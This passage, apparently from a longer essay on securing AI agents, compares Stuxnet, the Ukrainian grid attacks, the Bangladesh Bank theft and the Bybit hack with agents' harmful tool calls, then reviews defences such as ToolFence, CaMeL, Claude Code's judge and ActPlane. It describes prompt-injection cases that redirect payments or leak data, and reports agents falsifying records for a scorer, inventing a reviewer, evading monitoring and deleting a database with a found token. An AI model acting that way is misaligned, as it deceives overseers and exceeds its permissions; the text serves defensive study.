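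The argument is strongest for models that a laboratory has not released to the public, since outsiders have few other ways to reach them. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Even so, *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. The group could use the model without stealing its weights, but Anthropic could still shut off the group's access, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

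## Breaches of power grids, factories and payment systems

The group that reached Mythos Preview used a contractor's access. Earlier attackers had also entered Natanz through contractors. Natanz is the Iranian plant where a program called Stuxnet attacked uranium centrifuges in about 2009. Stuxnet is one of a few well-documented attacks in which the final, damaging step was a command that the receiving equipment or bank normally accepts. None of these attacks involved AI, and all began with ordinary break-ins. But investigators have traced which checks the commands passed, and some victims and their suppliers have since changed those checks.

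### Centrifuges that ran too fast

A gas centrifuge spins uranium at very high speed to separate its forms. Small computers called industrial controllers operate the valves and set the speed. According to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), the control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, an arrangement engineers call an air gap.

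The engineers who programmed the controllers still had to connect laptops to them. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study of the Stuxnet code, concludes that the attackers infected the laptops and USB sticks of outside contractors, who then carried the program into the plant. The version that security researchers discovered in 2010 used previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates that made its files look like legitimate drivers. It needed no such flaws in the controllers because their normal features let it install its own code. Langner considers product features, rather than bugs, the worst vulnerabilities in industrial control.

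This version attacked the rotors by changing their speed. They normally turned at 63,000 revolutions a minute, and Stuxnet ordered 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it ordered them to slow almost to a stop and then return to normal, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Albright and his colleagues calculate that the higher setting would have moved the rotor wall at 443 metres a second, while the aluminium could withstand 440 to 450 at most. The rotors may not have reached that speed in 15 minutes. The devices that drive the motors received each order as a valid request for a new speed from the usual controller.

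Operators would have had trouble noticing the attack. A monitoring screen takes its speed readings from the controller's memory, which the controller's normal program keeps up to date. Stuxnet suspended that program during the attack, so any screen that displayed rotor speed would have kept showing the last value from before it. Albright and colleagues add that Stuxnet switched off the warnings and safety controls in the devices that drove the motors.

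An earlier version of Stuxnet, which attacked gas pressure instead of rotor speed, hid its attack more elaborately. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and the pressure rose. It also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the separate devices meant to release the gas would register any pressure as normal. Langner corrects the many accounts that attribute the replay to the attack on rotor speed.

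The main failure was that operators could not see what Stuxnet was doing. They could have stopped the centrifuges, but their readings came from the controller that was causing the damage. A speed sensor wired to a separate display would have given them a reading that Stuxnet could not alter from the controller. Langner points out that staff in the hall had a crude independent check, since they could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down together if they had taken off their ear protection. The air gap was also incomplete, because it blocked network traffic but not the laptops that people carried past it.

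Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage Stuxnet did. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed. Up to 10% of these machines broke in a normal year, so a plant of that size might have lost about 870 anyway. The breakage was unusual because so many centrifuges failed at once. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out a bad batch of parts. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during those months. Langner estimates that the attack delayed Iran's programme by two years, and argues that the attackers wanted the damage to look like poor reliability.

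Iran's repairs are just as unclear. Its president said experts had found the attack and taken steps against it, and in November 2010 Iran briefly stopped enriching uranium at the plant without giving a reason. The supplier of the engineering software took two years to patch one of the flaws that had let Stuxnet spread. When Langner wrote in 2013, there was still no patch for the method of overwriting sensor readings, because it relied on a feature of the product that couldn't be removed without changing how the controllers worked.

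### Ukraine's power companies

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect a power line. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, found that the attackers had opened the breakers through the companies' own control software. The companies' computers also had malware on them, but none of it could have caused the outage by itself.

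The attackers had broken in months earlier by emailing employees Word and Excel files. When an employee opened one and allowed the small program inside it to run, the program installed malware, which the attackers appear to have used to record passwords. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account, is more cautious about the malware's role. Its investigators interviewed the companies' staff but could not examine the technical evidence independently. The two accounts agree that the attackers logged in with legitimate credentials. They connected from outside the control network through the companies' VPNs, which encrypt traffic but apparently required no second proof of identity.

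The control software received a well-formed command from a recognised account. It had no information about who was at the keyboard or whether anyone had planned to disconnect the line. Crews routinely have breakers opened so they can work safely, so the command itself was no cause for alarm. Visibility therefore failed at both the login and the command. Timing also failed for the human operators, who could not intervene in time because the attackers had taken over their workstations and locked them out.

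The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. One company reported losing 30 substations for three hours, which suggests that the published total of at least 27 for all three is too low. E-ISAC believes this too. The attackers then made recovery harder by wiping computers, destroying the software in devices that relayed commands to the substations, and scheduling a shutdown of backup power supplies. Thousands of calls also blocked the customer phone line of at least one company. Staff restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, which did not depend on the damaged computers. Two months later, the companies were still running with restrictions.

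E-ISAC recommends two-factor authentication for remote access, which would have made the stolen passwords less useful. It also suggests that the control software ask operators to confirm commands, although an intruder who controls an operator's workstation could presumably confirm them too. Its other suggestion for the software is to limit each workstation to one area of the grid. An intruder would then have to take over more than one workstation to black out the whole region, so the limit reduces the damage even when the software can't distinguish the intruder from the operator.

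### The same breakers by another route

E-ISAC warned in March 2016 that attackers facing such limits might bypass the workstation and send commands directly to the equipment. Nine months later, attackers did this at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. The outage lasted over an hour, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report*. The attackers had again entered through phishing emails and captured passwords, and reached the substation through a computer connected to both the office and control networks.

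Their malware, Industroyer, could communicate with grid equipment in four standard industrial protocols. *Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017) describes the part that used one of these protocols. If configured to, it first shut down the program that normally communicated with the substation. It then connected to the equipment and sent an ordinary on or off command to each numbered address in a range. The equipment's responses revealed which addresses belonged to switches, and the malware could then keep switching those. The security company ESET wrote, in a text reprinted by Information Security Buzz, that Industroyer "uses protocols in the way they were designed to be used".

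This was mainly a failure of coverage, because the commands never passed through the operators' software. A confirmation box or an area limit there would have had no effect. The equipment received every command, but in their basic form these protocols carry no proof of who sent it. For this case, E-ISAC had proposed making the equipment accept commands only from authenticated sources. That would stop a program like Industroyer on an unapproved machine, but not an intruder using an approved one, as in 2015, so a grid company needs protection in both the operators' software and the equipment.

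The attackers also tried to disable the substation's protective relays, which cut the power when they detect dangerous electrical conditions. The industrial security company Dragos believes the attackers were probably trying to cause physical destruction, but this part of the attack failed. Because the relays respond to the current in the line regardless of who sent the last command, they can limit the harm from a command that looks legitimate.

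### Payment orders from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, thieves tried to take $951 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent 35 payment requests through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to instruct one another. SWIFT authenticates the sending bank, and these messages came from Bangladesh Bank's system. Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Bangladesh Bank SWIFT Heist* notes that the thieves had compromised the bank's end of the connection, not SWIFT's infrastructure.

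The attackers again broke in by an ordinary method. The CyberSec Guru's *The $1 Billion SWIFT Heist* traces the break-in to a single compromised email credential, though some people also suspected help from inside the bank. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced the 2018 charge against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer accused of taking part in a conspiracy that included this theft.

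The New York Fed paid five of the requests, worth $101 million. It sent $20 million of this to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but a bank handling the transfer queried a misspelling of "foundation", and the money came back. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and Bangladesh recovered only part of it. The New York Fed held back the remaining 30 requests, worth about $850 million.

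| | Requests | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by the thieves | 35 | $951 million |
| Held back in New York | 30 | $850 million |
| Paid, then returned from Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million |
| Paid to accounts in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |

People who doubted the requests therefore stopped more than 90% of the theft by value, but chance played a large part. Cyber Escalation Atlas credits a typing error with triggering the manual review. Reuters reported in 2016 that the address of the Philippine bank branch also mattered, because it was on Jupiter Street and "Jupiter" appeared on an American sanctions list as the name of an unrelated shipping company. Without that coincidence, staff might not have looked so closely at the rest of the requests.

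Visibility failed because a valid SWIFT message proved which bank had sent it, but not that anyone at the bank had authorised the payment. The New York Fed had other useful information, such as the payees and amounts, and its staff used some of it once they began asking questions, but this was too late for the first five payments. Timing also failed in Dhaka, where the thieves' malware interfered with the printer that produced the bank's paper record of its SWIFT traffic. Staff took this for a routine fault and learned of the theft only when they got the printer working again on the Sunday, when the New York Fed was closed.

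SWIFT responded with a Customer Security Programme, which addresses break-ins by setting mandatory security standards for the machines that members connect to its network. SWIFT also began offering banks a daily report of the messages they had sent, compiled from its own records. A thief who controls a bank's computers can alter the bank's records, as these thieves tried to do, but not SWIFT's. However, the report can still arrive after the money has gone. SWIFT later added a service that checks payments in progress against a bank's own rules and can stop an unusual payment if one of those rules covers it.

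### Three signatures on the wrong transaction

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its money in a "cold" wallet, one whose keys stay offline, and at least three people had to approve each transaction from it. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what appeared to be a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. According to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the request they approved actually gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. The loss was over $1.4 billion, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025). The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

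Bybit prepared its transactions on a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes a report by the security firm Sygnia, which found that the attackers had apparently taken control of a Safe developer's computer. They used this access to change the website's code. Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* dates the change to 19 February, two days before the theft. The new code did nothing until Bybit's signers began their transfer, and someone removed it two minutes after the attack. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

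The altered page showed the signers the transfer they expected but sent their devices a different transaction to sign. According to the security company Hacken, this transaction contained a "delegatecall", an instruction that runs another program's code with the wallet's authority. The wallet became a confused deputy, using its control over Bybit's money for whoever wrote that code. The blockchain, the shared ledger that records such transactions, confirmed that enough of the right keys had signed this exact transaction, so it went through.

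The signers could not see what they were approving because the page they relied on had been altered to describe the transaction falsely. Requiring three of them gave less protection than it seemed to, since all three used the same page and were likely to make the same mistake. If each had an independent 10% chance of missing a fraudulent transaction, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 times. Adding a fourth or a tenth signer who relied on the same page would hardly have helped.

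The signers could also have checked the hardware devices that held their keys, which received the real transaction. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert who says that the signers approved it without checking the full details there. That is a fair criticism, though transaction data can be very hard to read on a small screen, and people who have made the same transfer many times have little reason to expect a difference. It would be better for a separate program to translate the transaction into plain language, and to refuse any transaction that changes who controls the wallet unless someone has arranged the change beforehand.

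Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and restored its service in stages. This removed the attackers' code and made a repeat of the same break-in harder. A customer who relies only on what the website displays would still be exposed if someone compromised the site another way. Hacken, which sells security services, proposes monitoring transactions automatically and adding a lock that can block suspicious ones before they take effect.

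### Attackers from outside and agents already inside

The last step in these cases resembles an agent's harmful tool call. The breaker, the New York Fed and the blockchain each received a correctly formatted request from a source it accepted. An AI agent with the same access could have sent the same request if it made a serious mistake. The attackers had to break in to get that access, but a company may give an agent similar access so that it can do its job.

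| Case | Access the attackers had to gain | Similar access that a company might give an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | The ability to load code onto the controllers | Permission to program industrial equipment |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Operators' passwords and a remote connection | An account in the control software |
| Ukraine, 2016 | A computer that could reach the substation | A direct connection to the equipment |
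| Bangladesh Bank | Control of the bank's SWIFT system | A key to the payment system |
| Bybit | Control of the page that signers read | The job of preparing transactions for approval |

Defenders get much less warning when nobody has to break in. Idaho National Laboratory identified 31 techniques in the 2016 grid attack, and the attackers used 29 of them before the event that alerted the company. These steps left 548 kinds of trace, and the laboratory judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 353 of them in the preceding 300 days. The 2015 attackers were also inside the networks for more than six months. An agent with its own account doesn't need to send phishing emails or steal passwords, so there may be no suspicious activity before the harmful command. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did misuse a token it had found, but the deletion took only nine seconds.

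However, a company has far more control over its agent than Bangladesh Bank had over the thieves. It can decide in advance what the agent's credentials allow, test the agent on a simulated system and record every call it makes. It can also stop the agent when something looks wrong, whereas Langner believes the people behind Stuxnet had no technical means of calling it off once it was running on the controllers.

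An agent that harms someone by accident is also less likely to hide it. Langner estimates that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went into concealment. If an agent at a similar plant set the wrong centrifuge speed by mistake, the controller's normal program would still be running, the screen would display the true speed and the usual alarms would sound. The agent would also have no reason to wipe the computers that staff need for repairs. Stuxnet is therefore poor evidence of how often an agent's honest mistakes would go unnoticed, though it is better evidence of how much damage is possible when the same system both acts and reports on its actions.

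That second situation can arise without a hostile plan. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records to satisfy an automatic scorer, and the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests invented a second reviewer to get its code accepted. In both cases, hiding the truth helped with the task. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". That advice suits this kind of agent well and is very close to the assumption behind AI control.

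The Bybit case applies most directly to approval prompts. If an agent writes the summary that a person approves, the person is relying on a description from the system they are supposed to check. The summary may be wrong even without any intent to deceive, because the agent may have misunderstood its own command. A program that the agent cannot change should build the prompt from the actual call and show the account, amount and object affected. When several people have to approve an action, at least one should check it through a separate system.

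The detection of the Bangladesh theft is a less reliable precedent for AI agents. A bank employee noticed a misspelled word, and language models rarely make spelling mistakes. Unusual behaviour is also harder to define for an agent than for a central bank. Bangladesh Bank seldom sent dozens of large requests at once, but an agent might make hundreds of calls an hour in its normal work, and a harmful call could match the others in timing and form.

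These attacks are famous because they did serious damage or came close to it, and they are included here because the harm came through valid commands. They show that such failures happen in well-guarded systems, but they can't be used to estimate how common those failures are compared with attacks that break a boundary and steal what is behind it. Better protection against phishing, stolen passwords and tampered software might have stopped these attackers before they could send a valid command. Those protections don't help when an agent already has the account, so more depends on the checks applied to a command after it is sent.

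## Checks that read what an action means

The breaker commands in Ukraine and the payment orders from Bangladesh Bank went through because the checks covered only the sender and format of each message, and both passed. For an AI agent, one way to close such a gap is to move the check up to a layer where it can tell what the action means. In most agents this is the framework, where a check can establish that an agent working for a particular person is about to send $100 to a particular account.

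### One decision for every call

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should decide on each tool call separately, instead of trusting an agent for a whole session because it holds a valid credential. Their account of what the decision depends on comes down to five kinds of fact:

- the principal, meaning the person whose authority the call uses and any agents that passed the task on
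- the action, such as a payment or a deletion
- the object it affects
- the values in the call, such as an amount
- the context, including the limits of the task, the time, and the source of the text that prompted the call

Per-call authorization then works roughly as follows:

1. Collect these facts from the call and from records that the model cannot edit.
2. Find a policy rule that covers this principal and action. If there is none, deny the call or ask a person.
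3. Compare the object, values and context with the rule's conditions, and deny the call if any condition fails.
4. If the rule requires approval, ask for it. Otherwise allow the call, and record it so that limits on later calls can count it.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model turns the request into a permission for exactly one payment. The agent then reads a planted message and tries to send the money to Mallory instead.

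| | Permission | Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | send_money | send_money | Match |
| Recipient | BillPay | Mallory | No match |
| Amount | $100 | $100 | Match |
| Payments left | 1 | 1 needed | Match |

A capability gate would check only the first row and let the payment through. ToolFence denies the payment because of the second row. The last row stops the agent from paying BillPay twice.

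Mellafe Zuvic's gate compares a recipient with a standing list, whereas ToolFence checks it against the current request. If the user asks the agent to pay whoever a certain bill names, ToolFence allows the payment only if the agent has opened that bill and the recipient appears in what it read. Anyone who can alter the bill could still redirect the payment, because the user has told the agent to rely on it.

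Permissions written in advance may also omit a step that the task turns out to need. In that case, ToolFence sends the proposed call to a second, isolated model, which can add a permission for it. The "ask" in the algorithm therefore goes to a model, which can make mistakes.

Deciding every call correctly does not limit the combined effect of the calls. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name this as one of the main unsolved problems. ToolFence's payment count helps within one task, but it does not track how many separate tasks have sent money to the same recipient.

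### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control addresses one kind of accumulation, in which an agent reads something private and later sends it out. Each piece of data carries labels for where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces inherits all their labels, and the system compares these with the destination before data leaves. An agent that has read a salary file could still email a supplier about deliveries, provided the email was produced only from the delivery schedule. A summary of the salaries would fail the check however the agent worded it, because its labels come from the data used to produce it.

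Language models make it difficult to track which inputs influenced an output. A model processes everything in its context together, so any sentence it writes might depend on anything it has read. A cautious system would have to give every output the labels of everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating these flows inside a model as an open research challenge.

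CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, avoids the problem by dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design and give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's address in a channel's messages and tell him about a meeting at 3 p.m. It would go like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the text there.
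2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them under a label that marks their source. The privileged model never reads them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address too.
4. Before sending, the interpreter gives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy, which is a small function that allows or denies the call.

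A planted instruction to forward the whole channel to Mallory can't change the steps, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the message. But a planted message could make that model return Mallory's address as Bob's. Only the fourth step can prevent this, for instance with a rule that a recipient's address must not come from an untrusted source. That rule would also block Bob's real address, which comes from the same messages, so the user would have to confirm it.

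### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, chat and travel accounts, some of which contain planted instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's own results as stopping nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests by other groups agree about the attacks but find a larger loss of usefulness. Li and colleagues ran both CaMeL and ToolFence with the model Qwen3-max:

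| | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | 55.2% | 45.2% | 62.1% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long-horizon attacks that succeeded | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

They also report that CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, and ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. Li and his co-authors designed ToolFence, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. But *SPA* (2026), which describes another system that plans first and tracks labels, reports a similar drawback. Its agent completed 52.6% of AgentDojo tasks without information-flow control and 27.8% with it.

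The last row of the table shows that the zeros above it do not hold for every kind of attack. It comes from a different benchmark, in which the attacker spreads a false justification over several records, so the harmful step comes only after several legitimate ones. Both defences more than halved the success rate, but about a third of these attacks still worked.

CaMeL fails some tasks because the privileged model has to write its program before anyone knows what the data will contain. The model needs exact documentation of what each tool returns, and it cannot handle a task whose steps are in the data. Li and his co-authors give the example of a website that emails a one-time code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page. A person would follow those instructions, but CaMeL can't because it is designed to stop outside text from adding steps.

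Stronger models write better programs, so CaMeL reduces their task completion less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The main finding concerns agents that use other agents as tools. In the demonstration, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicants' records from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction. A coordinating agent puts the resulting summary into a message to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the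 applicants' data to an outsider. All three agents run CaMeL correctly, but the data loses its label when it passes from one agent to the next.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents one field for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

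Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5, and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. On this test, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would make it somewhat less useful with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and that attackers who adapted their methods beat every leading model in a large trial. The reason to use CaMeL with the best models is therefore its guarantee that outside text cannot add steps, whatever the attacker writes.

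CaMeLoT adds a check on the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that call, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite map of possible steps, uses a model checker to search every path for a violation, and returns any violating path to the privileged model for repair. This can catch a forbidden sequence of calls even when each call is permitted on its own. Because the map simplifies loops, the method may reject some safe programs.

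None of these designs works well if the tool call itself has little meaning. An agent that operates a computer through its screen issues calls such as "click at this position", which might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, because they had to allow for many possible screens. Attackers could still steer the agent within its program. For example, when an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, the program's step for dismissing cookie notices led the agent to click through to the attacker's site. A policy on clicks could not prevent this without information about what was under the pointer.

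### Fixed rules and model-based judges

CaMeL's policies and ToolFence's comparisons are fixed rules, which always give the same answer for the same facts. They work well for checking a recipient or an amount, but less well for a request such as "clean up old branches", where the right action depends on what the user would want. Many products therefore use a second language model as a judge.

*Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (El Helou, Ryder and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed checks with checks made by models. The fixed checks compare the call the model requested with the one the application sends, so they catch an application that changes the account number on a transfer. They cannot detect that a planted instruction led the model to request the transfer. To catch that, one model summarises the user's task and another decides whether the tool suits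 it. The second model receives the tool's name and description but not the values in the call, so a payment to the wrong person during a payment task could pass both kinds of check.

Anthropic's judge for Claude Code does read the values. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first let through read-only tools and edits to files inside the project. Most other actions go to a model that makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to block too much. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step.

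| | Quick decision alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data thefts missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic reports an 83% catch rate, which means the judge missed 17% of overeager actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, then out of 10,000 actions the judge would stop about eight of the 10 overeager ones and also block about 40 harmless ones. These false alarms are tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to proceed, and the program stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

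In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic could not fix this by rewording the judge's instructions without losing more than it gained.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the judge with people, which the company's earlier figures did not. For the comparison, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. People working on their own projects may do better,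 since the testers had nothing of their own at risk, but the gap is large enough that the judge would probably still outperform a typical user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Some kinds of action are too risky to leave to a judgement about consent. Anthropic has since configured the judge never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The judge no longer has to decide whether the user consented to such an action, but it still has to recognise one.

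Agents have sometimes weakened or evaded monitoring, so a judge needs to run where the agent cannot change it. The agent should also have little influence over what the judge reads. Anthropic gives its judge only the user's messages and the tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the judge, and the tools' outputs, which might contain planted instructions.

### Actions that never appear as tool calls

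Checks on tool calls also miss whatever a tool starts while it runs. If a project requires an agent to run the tests before committing code, a rule in the framework can look for the commit command, but it will miss a commit inside a script the agent wrote earlier. Some commits therefore go unchecked even if the rule is correct.

*ActPlane* enforces rules in the Linux kernel, which handles the start of every process, but the rules come from a higher layer. An agent that has read the project translates "run the tests before committing" into a rule that names the project's test command. The kernel then blocks any commit unless that command has succeeded since the code last changed. *ActPlane* also applies information-flow control to processes and files. For example, a process that opens a file of passwords receives a label, which spreads to any file it writes or process it starts, and a rule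 can block network connections from any process with that label.

The kernel can accept such rules from an agent because they can only add restrictions. Rules that a person or another program loaded before the agent started stay in force, so a hijacked agent can weaken only the rules it wrote itself.

The ActPlane evaluation used 38 rules from real projects and 190 recorded sessions. In 114 of these sessions, the agent broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three tool-level checks detected 34% to 40% and missed nearly all the violations that involved harmless-looking files. A session counted as ending well if the agent returned to the rules after a violation or finished permitted work undisturbed. This happened in 75.8% of sessions with ActPlane and in 45% to 49% with the tool-level checks.

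Explanations account for much of this result. When ActPlane blocked an action without giving a reason, the share of good outcomes fell to 53.7%, because most agents did not correct their behaviour after a bare refusal. The kernel checks slowed agents' work by only 1.9%, and a heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel, by at most 8.4%.

Kernel enforcement still misses meaning that exists only at higher layers. ActPlane does not inspect file contents, so it cannot enforce a rule against writing passwords into code. A rule that names the usual commit program also does not cover another program that does the same thing.

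### Turning a request into a policy

Somebody has to write the policy that all these checks enforce, and enforcing the wrong policy perfectly does not help. This is the most serious objection to moving checks up to the level of meaning, because the meaning is often missing from what the user wrote.

Programmers already write many rules for their agents in instruction files kept with their code. The ActPlane team collected such files from 64 popular projects and found 1,361 policies, of which 1,127 concerned something a computer system could observe. Only 26.4% of these 1,127 could be enforced as written. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update.

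Existing settings express few such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in these files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but human reviewers upheld only about a third of the matches it reported, so that figure is too high. A permission pattern can block a named command or file, but it cannot express "never commit secrets", because that rule depends on what a file contains.

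Models can do much of the work of translating policies into rules. GPT-5.5 wrote valid rules for all 607 policies that ActPlane could in principle enforce, at about three cents each. But valid rules can still be wrong: in the test with 190 sessions, some were too narrow and missed violations, while others were too broad and caused 17 of the 18 false alarms. When the team gave the model evidence of the 28 violations that had not ended well, its revised rules dealt with 26 of them. In practice, a company would discover that a rule misses a violation only after an agent commits one.

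Translation also depends on someone having stated the rule. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic judges in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with loosely worded requests. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only that user's own files, but this limit isn't in the request. The judges approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope.

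Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A judge could have guessed those rules or asked about them, but it could not have derived them from the information it had. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to do the detailed review and the program treats a refusal as a block.

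Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and had the judges reconsider the same actions:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents themselves received the extra sentence and restarted the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The missing sentence had caused most of the failures. These results are consistent with Anthropic's much lower miss rate, because the benchmark deliberately leaves the scope unclear, while Anthropic's cases come from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone later flagged it.

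Some errors remained even with clear rules. In one run, Codex rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the possible damage to be small or reversible. A fixed rule would do better here, since an action the user has not authorised should not go ahead just because it is minor.

Other errors came from missing facts. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool output. In a separate comparison that averaged over several models, judges with clear rules approved 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. But Anthropic withholds outputs from its judge because they may contain planted instructions. A trusted program could look up the owner and give the judge only that fact, as Anthropic already does when it tells its judge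 whether a code repository is public or private.

Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were always complete and correct. The study does not show how often real users would write such a sentence, or how often an agent would have to interrupt them to get one. Andrew could have protected the stranger at his gym by telling the agent to change only his own reservations, but he had no reason to think of this until he learned that the booking service allowed changes to other people's. A default rule that limits agents to their user's own property would cover both the gym and the experiment files. It would also stop an administrator's agent from deleting files left by former colleagues until the administrator gave permission.

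## Checks at the point where the effect occurs

The second way to match the layers is to put the check where the effect happens. An ownership check in the gym's booking service would have blocked the cancellation whether Andrew's agent had used a purpose-built tool, a script or a web browser. The protective relays in Ukraine's grid also work this way.

Such a check has good coverage because every route to the harm ends at the same place. However, it often has little information about an action's purpose. A payment service has no record of what a user asked an agent to do, so it can't determine whether a customer deserves a $50 refund. But it can add up the refunds and stop paying when the total gets too high, which limits the damage from bad refunds that every other check missed.

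### A bound on the loss

Suppose a process starts doing harm, and the check at the point of effect lets through at most an amount r in each unit of time. Someone stops the process after a time T. The total loss L then satisfies

L ≤ rT + U,

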